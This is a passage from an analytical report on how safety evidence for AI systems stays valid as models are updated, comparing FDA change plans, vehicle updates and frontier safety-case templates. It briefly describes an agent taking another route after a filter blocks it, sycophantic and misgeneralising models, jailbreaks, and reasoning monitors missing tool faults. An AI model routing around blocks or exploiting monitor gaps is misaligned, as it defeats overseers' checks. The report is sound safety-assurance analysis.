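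*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), however, reports that adding safety examples does not reliably preserve safe behaviour when fine-tuning continues. It argues that this is because models learn to refuse as an isolated habit, unlike the rest of their behaviour, and later training easily overwrites it. Safety examples worked better when the answers sounded natural for the model and addressed the particular request. More frequent training may therefore achieve little if the examples are poor. Chan considers full reinforcement-learning post-training too expensive to repeat. A small amount of daily training might be affordable for one shared model, but much less so for a million personal copies, and every update produces another model to test.

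The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually check a model's internal mechanisms as it learns. If they knew which features produced refusals, a program could inspect those features after every update and might find damage before the behaviour changed. Methods for tracking features as a model learns are not yet mature. Intact features would also not prove that the model still refuses, since models with tools usually still took most of the unsafe actions after the refusal signal was restored. When a model learns by storing notes, its weights stay the same, so the check would have to examine its internal activity while it reads the notes.

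Das and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard, a monitor that reads the assistant's written reasoning. On one model, Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from changed tools. When the fault is inside a tool, the assistant's reasoning about using it can look harmless even though the result is harmful.

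### Notes that people can read and delete

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning is much less risky if the changes are readable and if they are bounded, so that the system cannot move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. If a system learns by writing text, an operator can search its notes, filter new ones before they take effect and delete bad ones. If a model has learned something bad in its weights, the operator can go back to an old checkpoint, but then loses everything useful the model has learned since.

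There is some evidence that deletion works. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), models gave far fewer unsafe answers after the researchers removed their accumulated memories.

Readable memory still has drawbacks. Nobody will read 50,000 notes, and the dangerous ones may look harmless. Agents that share a file can pass bad habits to one another, and an agent can copy a text file more easily than it can copy weights. Deleting a note doesn't recall the emails the agent sent because of it. Text may also be too limited for the hardest work. The essay quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who thinks a model would have to keep changing its weights to invent new fields of knowledge. If he is right, companies that want such results will be tempted to accept the greater risk.

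For most uses, memory is at present better kept as a small amount of text. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that memory be minimal, reviewable and revocable by default. The clinic could follow this by holding new notes in a queue. Once a week, a nurse would reject any that go too far, such as the one about chest pain after exercise, and the clinic would rerun its 3,000 test messages with the remaining notes before putting them into use. Between reviews, the notes in use would be as fixed as the weights. The drawback is that if a nurse corrects the assistant on Monday, it may keep making the same mistake until the next review.

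## Approving changes in advance and re-checking only part of the argument

The clinic would rerun its 3,000 test messages for every weekly batch of notes and every new filter, tool or checkpoint. Engineers have proposed two ways to reduce this kind of work for narrower systems. With a change envelope, a regulator approves a set of future changes and the tests each must pass, and the maker can then carry out those changes without applying again. With partial re-assurance, the maker works out which parts of the safety case a change affects and replaces only those.

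### What a change control plan contains

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a change envelope for medical devices containing AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A maker usually has to make a new submission to change the device significantly. Since December 2022, US law has waived that requirement for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan the FDA has already authorised.

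The FDA describes these plans in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version, which has the same three parts and six example devices.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical changes are retraining on more data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a group of patients it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or a program will make the change. The FDA will consider plans for devices that update themselves, and suggests that makers set boundaries for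 those updates. This is more permissive than EASA's guidance, which excludes online learning.

In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and sets the pass marks in advance. It must compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and check that properties it did not intend to change are still acceptable. If a new version fails because of the planned change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

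The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker carries out all of them.

The FDA applies these plans strictly. The device must keep its intended use, and the maker generally needs a new submission to change the plan itself. In one of the agency's examples, a company's plan allows it to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings. The company does so, but has to test the software against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in the plan. It needs a new submission because it did not follow the plan's method, even though the plan allowed the retraining. A maker that departs from its plan and releases the device anyway can face seizure of the device or a court injunction.

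### The patient-monitor example

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices monitors patients in intensive care. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable. Under the plan for this device, the maker may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's.

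The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points. If a new version is exactly as sensitive as the original, the number of recorded emergencies the maker needs for an 80% chance of demonstrating that it is within the margin is about

*n* ≈ 7.84 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 1,570

for each version. Running both versions on the same recordings would usually reduce this number.

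Comparing each new version with the original keeps small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 3 points of the one before, ten updates could lower the sensitivity from 90% to 60% without any of them failing. Under the FDA's rule, the tenth version still has to reach 87%.

The FDA describes two possible outcomes. In the first, false alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the margin, so the maker updates the labelling, tells its users and releases the new version without a new submission. In the second, false alarms and sensitivity stay the same, but the retrained model can now predict instability before it begins. To add this to the device's approved uses, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

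In this example, the FDA is concerned about a new use that the maker wants to claim. A company that sells an alarm can decide not to offer predictions. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less control, because users can discover a new ability and start using it the day the checkpoint is released, even if the developer hasn't mentioned it.

### Plans in use

Few makers have adopted these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, the researchers consider this a missed opportunity and think there must be barriers nobody has identified. They also found that public documents listed the permitted changes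 for only 90% of the plans, so a hospital can't always find out what its device's maker is allowed to alter.

At least one device with a change control plan appears to use a general language model. On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication, and authorised a plan with it. McGuireWoods, a law firm, reports that UpDoc's maker calls it the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. However, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI.

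The disagreement may come from UpDoc's design. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol. The software carries out a treatment plan specified by a clinician, which limits how a change to the language model could affect a patient's medication, although a new model could still misunderstand what the patient reports. A change plan permits only the changes it lists, and it is uncertain whether UpDoc's allows the company to replace the language model.

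In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and changes no policy. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual sampling to be practical. This is also a problem for change plans, because the maker has to test every version it releases under such a plan.

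The discussion paper includes change control plans among the ways to manage updates. It also requests comment on how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a model that another company supplies, as Arnold &amp; Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. Innolitics proposes repeating a performance test every night and advises device makers to negotiate fixed model versions and notice of changes. A nightly test might reveal that a supplier has replaced the model, but patients may already have used the new one by then. A plan can't authorise that replacement unless the device maker can run the required tests first.

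The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, because a study done before release describes one version that the maker froze months earlier. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them. Lenz adds that current rules require new verification when a maker changes the design, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Monitoring could detect some of that drift, but only after patients had been exposed to it.

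### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

Under UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, an authority certifies a carmaker's process for managing software updates, for up to three years at a time. The carmaker does not have to list future changes in advance. Before each update, it must assess whether the update affects any system covered by the vehicle's type approval, such as the brakes. If the update affects the approval, the carmaker must return to the authority before releasing it. Inspectors can use an identification number to check which approved software a vehicle carries.

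The FDA reviews specific changes in advance, whereas the vehicle authority relies on the manufacturer to classify its updates correctly. A manufacturer can often do this with confidence because the music player and the brakes run on separate computers. A language model has no such separation, since it uses the same weights to write a poem and to refuse a request for malware.

### Transfer assurance

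Partial re-assurance starts after a change. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer who retrains a component would currently have to repeat the whole AMLAS process, however small the change. The paper proposes transfer assurance, in which the developer keeps some parts of the safety case fixed and re-assesses the rest.

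The developer starts with a complete AMLAS safety case and searches its evidence, assumptions and context for conditions whose failure would invalidate the argument. The developer then sets up a monitor for each condition and records its purpose, so that anyone who later responds to an alert can find the claim that may no longer hold.

Their main example is a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87, which the safety case accepts partly because the system should meet the relevant kind of object only once in every ten hours. If 0.87 is the chance of classifying each such object correctly, the expected number of mistakes per hour is

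0.1 × (1 − 0.87) = 0.013

or about one every 77 hours. If the objects become twice as common, mistakes will happen about every 38 hours, even though the classifier is as accurate as before. Picardi and colleagues therefore suggest a monitor that counts how often the classifier reports the object.

The developer has to decide what count should trigger an alert. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reports match the real encounters and that encounters occur independently. The system should then report about 10 objects in 100 hours. If the monitor alerts the developer at 17 reports, it will give a false alarm in about 3% of 100-hour periods and detect a doubling of the rate about 78% of the time.

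Other monitors check the model's answers without human labels. A car that detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably made a mistake. If a pedestrian vanishes between two video frames, there may be a fault in the detector or the camera. A monitor for a speech recogniser trained on adults' voices could detect when a child is speaking.

An alert, which Picardi and colleagues call a response trigger, starts the change analysis. A developer who wants to improve the model can also start the analysis without an alert. People then assess how the change affects the safety case and record their reasoning in an impact report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect a program to do this, because it requires understanding both the monitor and the argument. The team may keep the model but restrict its use, for example by keeping the system away from the conditions that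 caused the alert.

If the team decides to retrain, it plans the retraining and the new assurance work together, so it can choose a training method that reduces the checking needed afterwards. With transfer learning, for example, engineers keep many layers of a network fixed and train only the others on new data. When a classifier has to recognise a new subclass of object, the team might collect a small set of images and relabel some old ones. It would have to justify the new images and labels, but might not need to repeat its work on the old data or the frozen layers.

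The team then repeats only the affected AMLAS activities, updates the safety case and revises the monitors to match the case's new assumptions. Once the system is back in use, the cycle can start again.

Picardi and colleagues illustrate this process with short examples and leave applying it to real problems for future work. They consider only offline retraining, and don't yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a model that learns incrementally. They also give no guidance on choosing between collecting more data, relabelling existing data and restricting the system's use. They accept that it may be impossible to predict how even a small change in the data will affect a model. If so, the team can't know in advance which evidence about the model's behaviour it can keep.

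Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had already proposed updating a safety case during operation in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance*. They described a continuous cycle in which engineers identify the uncertainties in an argument, monitor them, analyse what the data mean for the claims, and respond. They wanted to make the argument formal enough for software to make some updates. For example, a rule might withdraw part of the argument when an assumption fails, or ask an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops.

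Picardi, Habli and colleagues object that this earlier work did not consider how to update the argument for a machine-learning component. Like an AMLAS argument, a dynamic safety case can show which claims have lost support after an update, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

### When a change stays local

Change plans and transfer assurance both work best when the developer can describe a change in advance and its effects stay local. The second requirement, the locality condition, is that the developer can identify the inputs a change may affect and show that the system treats all others exactly as before.

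Suppose the clinic wants its assistant to use the appointment calendar. Ordinary software recognises messages that ask for an appointment, which make up 5% of the total, and adds the next free time before passing them to the model. The other 95% reach the same model in the same form as before. If *s* is the share of messages affected and *p* is the failure rate among them after the change, then

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *s* × *p*

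The clinic's original 3,000 clean tests gave an upper limit of 0.1%. If it now runs 300 clean tests on appointment messages, the limit for those is 1%, and the limit for all messages is

0.1% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.15%

Each of the two limits has 95% confidence, so by the union bound both hold with at least 90% confidence. Establishing 0.15% from scratch at 90% confidence would take about 1,500 clean tests, so reusing the old results reduces the new testing by about four-fifths. But if the change could affect every message, *s* would be 1 and the same 300 tests would give a limit of 1.1%. The new tests alone give a limit of 1%, so the clinic would then do better to ignore the old results.

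Here is how some common changes to a frontier system compare:

| Change | Can the developer describe it beforehand? | Do the effects stay local? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that only blocks finished answers | Yes | Usually, in a chat where each answer stands alone |
| A lookup that ordinary software performs | Yes | Yes, if all other inputs reach the model unchanged |
| A tool that the model decides when to use | Yes | Not necessarily, because the tool's description is part of every prompt |
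| A new line in the system prompt | Yes | No, since it can affect any answer |
| A new reinforcement-learning run | Only its data, rewards and aims | No, since it changes the weights that produce every answer |

The filter resembles the added safety monitor in Salako and colleagues' strongest example, because it only lets through answers the old system would also have given. The developer mainly has to check that the filter doesn't block too many good answers, but blocking an answer can also be dangerous. If the filter stops the clinic's assistant from labelling a message about chest pain, the software must send that message to a nurse instead of leaving it unread.

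The argument for filters is weaker when the model works as an agent. If a filter blocks one of its commands, the agent may try another route to the same goal, one the old system would never have taken. The developer then has to test both what the filter stops and what the agent does after a block.

A narrow tool can fail the locality condition in a less obvious way. If the clinic gives the model a calendar tool and lets it decide when to use it, the prompt for every message has to describe the tool. Models with tools sometimes refuse fewer harmful requests, so the clinic can't assume that the model will handle messages unrelated to appointments as it did before. Using ordinary software for the lookup avoids this problem but makes the assistant less flexible.

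### Unchanged weights and changed behaviour

A developer might try to make retraining local by leaving most of the weights alone, as in transfer learning. Even a simple image classifier shows why this may fail. Such a network usually gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all classes

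Suppose the network is shown a photograph of a stop sign and gives "stop sign" a score of 2 and "other sign" a score of 1. The probability of a stop sign is 73%. Engineers now add a third class, "temporary sign", and train only the new weights for its score. If the new class gets 2.2 for the same photograph, its probability is 47%, and the probability of a stop sign falls to 39%. The network now gives the wrong answer, although every old weight is unchanged.

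The team can keep its old photographs and labels, but it has to run them through the new network to find out whether the network still recognises stop signs. For a small classifier this takes little effort, and transfer assurance may save a great deal of work on data and requirements. For a frontier model, testing the behaviour is much of the work, and transfer assurance can't safely leave it out.

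Language-model developers can also fine-tune a model by adding a small correction to its fixed weights. At one layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. In its simplest form, the correction consists of two more lists, *u* and *v*, and the layer's output becomes

*Wx* + *u*(*v* · *x*)

where *v* · *x* is a single number that measures how closely *x* lines up with *v*. If each list has 4,096 entries, *W* contains about 16.8 million weights and the correction only 8,192 numbers, or 0.05% as many. Yet unless *u* is all zeros, the correction changes the layer's output for every input except those where *v* · *x* is exactly zero.

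The effect then spreads because later layers work on the altered output, and each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. The correction may be too small to matter for most requests, but a developer can't establish this from the share of weights that changed. Narrow training can affect unrelated requests, as when GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery after being trained on bad car advice.

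Training a model on a narrow task doesn't guarantee that its other behavior will stay the same either. The maker of the patient monitor can measure sensitivity and false alarms after retraining, and those two figures describe most of what the device does. A developer who trains a general-purpose model to write better code can measure the quality of the code, but would also need a list of everything that should stay the same, with a test for each item.

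### Using a plan without locality

A frontier developer could still write a change control plan for its monthly post-training run. It could describe the method, name the intended improvements, set the pass marks before training, and compare each checkpoint with both the original and the latest version. It could state what would make it restore an older checkpoint. These commitments would make it harder to excuse a bad result, especially if an outside body had approved them.

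Plans approved in advance would not have prevented every bad update. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, so a plan based on its existing tests would probably have allowed the release. A regulator who approves such a plan approves a way of checking future models without knowing what those models will do. The FDA can accept a similar arrangement for the patient monitor because a retrained monitor still performs only one task.

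The developer can reserve reduced testing for changes whose effects it can confine, and fully assess each new checkpoint.

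## How published frontier templates limit their claims in time

A developer that fully assesses each checkpoint still has to decide how long the result stays valid and what would invalidate it sooner. Since 2024, researchers have published templates for frontier safety cases that a developer can fill in for a particular system. Most concern very serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid. The templates include three methods to stop developers from relying on a claim after its evidence is out of date.

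| Device | Changes it can deal with | Who has to notice a breach | How late the notice can come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the claim to a named version, setting and period | Any of the four kinds, if the developer has listed it, because the change ends the claim | Whoever controls the part that changed | Not at all, since the evidence stops applying when the change happens |
| Adding a margin below the danger level | Better scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning, and sometimes the developer's own updates | Whoever follows progress in those methods | Until the improvements have used up the margin |
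| Monitoring an assumption, with a required response | Any of the four kinds, if it affects something the developer measures | The developer, its hired attackers or an outside auditor | The time the harm takes to develop, minus the time the response takes |

### Naming a version, a setting and a period

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes a time limit in its definition of a safety case. A developer argues that its AI systems, together with the software and people around them, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period in which the systems operate in a stated setting. To extend the window, the developer needs a reassessment, much as companies in other industries must renew their certificates.

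Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe during the window, so the length of the window matters a great deal. If a developer renews a one-month window twelve times, with a risk of 0.1% each time, the risk over the year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹² ≈ 1.2%

A developer that shortens its windows to keep up with its updates therefore has to lower the threshold too. To stay at 0.1% a year, it would need a threshold of about 0.008% a month. Buhl and colleagues avoid this by stating the limit per year. In their example, the risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million a year.

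A model can change during its deployment window. A developer arguing that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe has to show that its models will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". Clymer and colleagues give the example of a model that can't help anyone make a biological weapon when it is released, but works out the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. An expiry date limits how far such changes can go, but the developer still has to account for changes before that date.

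The same framework deals with customer fine-tuning partly by assuming that companies with fine-tuning access will follow the terms of service, which a developer might have to justify. This may be fair for deliberate abuse, but a customer can also weaken a model's refusals with ordinary training data, without breaking any rule.

Buhl and colleagues mention two years as a possible time limit on a safety case. A model updated as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would receive about ten major updates in that time, so another condition of the case would almost always fail before the date passed. For such a model, the list of changes that require a new case matters much more than the date.

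A newer example, the worked case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), has a shorter period and a stricter rule for updates. It concerns a company called RobotCorp, whose AI system has permission to merge changes into its code. The main claim covers this system and its updates for three months. If any part of the listed configuration changes, for instance from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the updated system must pass revalidation before it regains its merge rights.

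Under this rule, a change of version is enough to suspend the permission, even without signs of harm. The company is also more likely to comply because it gives up only one permission instead of shutting down the whole system. However, the rule works only for changes that appear in the configuration record. OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 involved no new version. If the record contained only a general model name, changes like these would leave the merge rights in place.

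The record also has to describe the whole system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Someone who later gave the model a memory, or gave another department access to it, would not know whether the claim still applied.

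The review took six people about one day a week for three months, which is as long as RobotCorp's claim lasts. An outside team working at that speed would finish only as the claim expired. Short periods therefore favour quick internal checks over slow independent ones. To avoid this, outsiders could review the argument and the tests thoroughly once, then check only the new results at each renewal.

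### Leaving room for later improvements

Buhl and colleagues give the most specific validity condition in these templates. Their sample case includes a buffer for "one year of expected capability improvements from scaffolding and prompting" and another for further training. They write that once "these buffers have been surpassed, a new safety case must be prepared." If the developer's forecast of a year's progress was about right, it doesn't have to revise the claim when someone publishes a slightly better prompt.

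The training buffer is harder to interpret because its wording, "additional training using over 10% of pre-training compute", sets no upper limit. Buhl and colleagues presumably mean training up to that amount. Their imaginary model used 10²⁶ operations in pretraining, so the limit would be 10²⁵. If each weekly post-training run used 2 × 10²³ operations, the developer would reach it after 50 weeks.

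Compute is a poor measure of some changes, though, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A buffer measured in compute may suit a claim about what a model can do, but it does not protect a claim that the model will refuse.

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only a simplified cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack. They don't expect testers to find the best possible scaffold, so the developer has to show either that the margin is large enough for future scaffolds or that it can track progress and withdraw the model in time. They expect this kind of argument to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities already, so there would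 be no margin to measure.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model doesn't give attackers significant help with hacking. Testers can't see everything attackers might use, because some people keep their best scaffolds secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than the testers' own. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a margin, with the capability threshold set low enough that a moderate improvement in the real world would still not make the model dangerous.

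According to Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds set below the dangerous levels. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that any models it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay below the dangerous level too. The other templates mostly leave the developer's own updates to a new assessment.

Barrett and colleagues object that the developer is trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety case says the model lacks. One example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, which also makes a product more useful. They want the case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid. A developer can forecast its own next model better than a scaffold built by an outsider, because it knows the planned data and compute. But it also has a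 commercial reason to forecast that the next model will need no new safety case.

Nobody has established how large a margin should be, and changing the scaffold alone once raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of tasks by 44 points. A margin also works only for measurable quantities that change gradually. Scores on hacking exercises roughly qualify, but sycophancy doesn't, because a new scaffold can increase or reduce it.

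### Monitoring an assumption and preparing a response

Goemans and colleagues ask the developer for three plans. The first is for monitoring the system and the wider threat, with help from government and from groups that share information about attacks. The second, a revision protocol, describes how the developer will update the safety case if the situation changes. The third, an emergency protocol, describes how the developer will take the system offline if the case is failing.

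They also say these plans might not be enough, because harm could happen before the monitors detect it, particularly if the weights are public, and because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

All three plans support a single claim, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of novel attacks (attacks unlike any seen before). For familiar kinds of attack, the template relies on test results, and the evaluator watches public leaderboards and technical forums for better ways to get results out of similar models. A new checkpoint would undermine those test results first. A developer using the template should therefore start the revision protocol for every new checkpoint, as well as for any change in the threat.

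Buhl and colleagues apply monitoring more widely. They say that if a safety case relies on a certain rate of successful refusals, the developer should measure the actual rate after release. The developer should also update the case at regular intervals or after certain events, such as a significant improvement in scaffolding or a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards).

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed timetable. It describes a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, bans offenders and pays for reports of jailbreaks. A red team hired to play the attackers looks for ways past these safeguards for as long as the assistant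 is in use. A mathematical model converts the time the red team needs into an estimate of yearly harm. If the forecast harm approaches a set threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To find out whether a month is quick enough, they simulate the worst case, in which somebody publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. The risk doesn't jump immediately, because a novice still needs a long time to carry out an attack. With their example figures, it takes three months to cross the threshold. If *L* is that time and *R* is the time the developer needs to respond, the developer can notice the problem at most

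*L* − *R* = 3 − 1 = 2 months

after it begins. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and the three months depends on uncertain estimates. For a threat that can cause harm within a few days, *L* is smaller than *R* and no warning would come early enough. They leave such threats for future work.

The imaginary developer retrains the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so frequent updating is one of the safeguards that the case relies on. However, the three-month figure also depends on how much help the assistant could give without any safeguards. If a new checkpoint were better at the dangerous task and the risk crossed the threshold in six weeks, the developer would have about two weeks to notice a jailbreak instead of two months.

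The red team might miss this change, because the assistant could be just as hard to jailbreak as before. The developer's stated policies require tests of dangerous capabilities before deployment, but only safeguard tests continue afterwards. To keep the timetable valid, the developer would have to treat each new checkpoint as a new deployment, or at least repeat the capability tests often.

The misuse case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone outside the company could remove them. This is reasonable if people can use the assistant only through the company's service, although a customer who fine-tuned it might weaken the refusals and leave only the filters. The assumption would be false if the weights were published. The 2024 framework has the same limitation.

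In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues recommend that outside auditors monitor the system continuously and that regulators revoke its certificate as soon as evidence undermines the safety case. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after each round of design or testing, with a separate program for reviewers and a registry of approved versions. This would help reviewers find the right evidence for each version, but they would still have to judge whether it was good enough. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a developer infers that a new model is safe because two earlier versions ran safely for over a year and the new one does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. OpenAI could have made much the same argument for the sycophantic GPT-4o.

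### A short claim and five changes

A developer can use the definitions in the template by Goemans and colleagues to claim that its model can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in hacking, and it then has to show that this is true. The non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, who has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

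Some current frontier models could not support this claim, because Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026. The example therefore uses a much weaker, imaginary model called Wren, with invented numbers.

| Part | Wren's safety claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | A technical non-expert using Wren can't find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice |
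| Version | Checkpoint 14, and copies that customers fine-tune through the developer's service on up to 10,000 examples |
| Tools from the developer | Web search, and a program that runs code without internet access |
| Evidence | Apprentices solve 40% of 200 hacking exercises. Wren solves at most 18%, after testers tried several scaffolds and fine-tuned it on 10,000 solved exercises |
| Margin | The claim holds while Wren's best score with any scaffold is 30% or less |
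| Period | January 1 to March 31, 2027 |
| Triggers | A new checkpoint, a new tool from the developer, a much better public scaffold, or a real attack that used Wren |
| Response | Retest within 14 days of learning of the trigger, and suspend access if the score is above 30% |

The 12 points between 18% and 30% are for future improvements. The gap between 30% and 40% allows for errors in measurement. If Wren solves 30% of 200 exercises, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is about

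0.30 + 1.645 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.35

This leaves about five points for differences between the exercises and real systems, assuming that the figure for apprentices is accurate.

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases checkpoint 15 after a week of post-training | Lapses | The claim names checkpoint 14 |
| A security company fine-tunes Wren on 8,000 private reports of software flaws | Undetermined | The number of examples is allowed, but they may teach more than the testers' exercises did |
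| The developer adds a tool that searches code for flaws | Lapses | The tool isn't on the list |
| The developer gives Wren a memory that lasts between sessions | Undetermined | No line of the claim covers memory |
| A stranger publishes a better scaffold, and Wren scores 26% with it | Stands | The score is still below 30% |

After the weekly update, the claim about checkpoint 14 is still true, but it no longer describes the model customers are using. If the developer releases a checkpoint every week, the claim stops being useful after seven days, so the expiry date in March makes no difference. The developer could extend the claim to every checkpoint that scores 30% or less on the same exercises. This would be practical, since a computer can grade them, but the margin would then have to cover gains from updates as well as from anyone's scaffolds. If each of 12 weekly updates added one point,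 Wren would reach 30% even without a better scaffold.

It is undetermined whether the claim holds for the security company's fine-tuned copy, because the company's data may be better than the testers'. The developer can find out by running the exercises on the finished copy before serving it. The claim would very probably hold for a clinic's copy of Wren fine-tuned on patients' messages, since the testers had already trained Wren directly on hacking. The clinic's copy might refuse fewer requests, but this claim doesn't depend on refusals.

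The developer can retest before releasing its own new tool, but a customer could connect the same tool through separate software without telling anyone. Under this claim, the customer's tool counts as part of a scaffold, so whether the claim still holds depends on Wren's score with that tool, even if nobody has measured it. The testers should therefore try any tool that customers could easily connect, including tools the developer doesn't plan to offer.

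Wren's claim has the same gap on memory that Barrett and colleagues found in the DeepMind case. Wren might save a method that worked in one session and use it again in the next. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that malicious users could also feed bad data to a model that keeps learning. The developer could exclude memory from the claim, or repeat the exercises with successful attempts already stored in memory. *Context Scaling* recommends that incident records identify the retrieved passage, tool output, memory entry or update that led to a harmful decision. After an attack, such a record would help the developer decide which condition to add.

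The claim still holds with the better scaffold, but only four points of the margin for improvements remain. Nobody knows that until the developer runs the test. If a non-expert needs four weeks for an attack and the retest takes 14 days, the developer has the remaining two weeks to learn about the scaffold and cut off access. A criminal group that keeps its scaffold private would never set off the trigger.

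RobotCorp's rule suggests that a system with an undetermined result should lose the permission in question until someone has done the test. Wren's developer could do this by leaving memory switched off and refusing to serve the security company's copy. If it had published the weights, it could do neither, and every downloaded copy would still work after the claim expired on March 31.

### Safe to release, or safe throughout its life

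Feakins and colleagues object to this literature's focus on the moment of release, and draw a comparison with aircraft engines. The safety argument for an engine includes a test of what happens when a bird hits it, but also covers the design decisions made over years of development. They think a frontier developer should likewise explain what it did during training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or whether it considered the risks of a new design before building it.

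They criticise the idea of a deployment window because it separates the decision to release a model from the decisions made while training it. They also object that Goemans's template supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. This matters for a changing model because the evidence includes the plans for monitoring, revision and emergencies. A written plan to take a model offline doesn't show that the company would do so in time, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the pressure to keep it online.

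Barrett and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing the DeepMind case. They regard capability tests as useful evidence about a model at one moment, but argue that a high-stakes decision also needs evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, as such a decision would in aviation or nuclear power.

The criticism is too harsh about the period after release. Buhl and colleagues advise developers to start the safety case during development, use it to choose safeguards, and keep updating it once the system is in use. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but find it brief. Most of the misuse example is about keeping risk low during deployment, and Clymer and colleagues describe developing a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification".

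The criticism that the templates assume a frozen model is much fairer for the period before release. Some facts about a new checkpoint, such as whether the reward accidentally took the model's written reasoning into account, can only come from records of its training. A developer that frequently updates its model needs such records for every checkpoint, and the templates give little guidance on keeping them.

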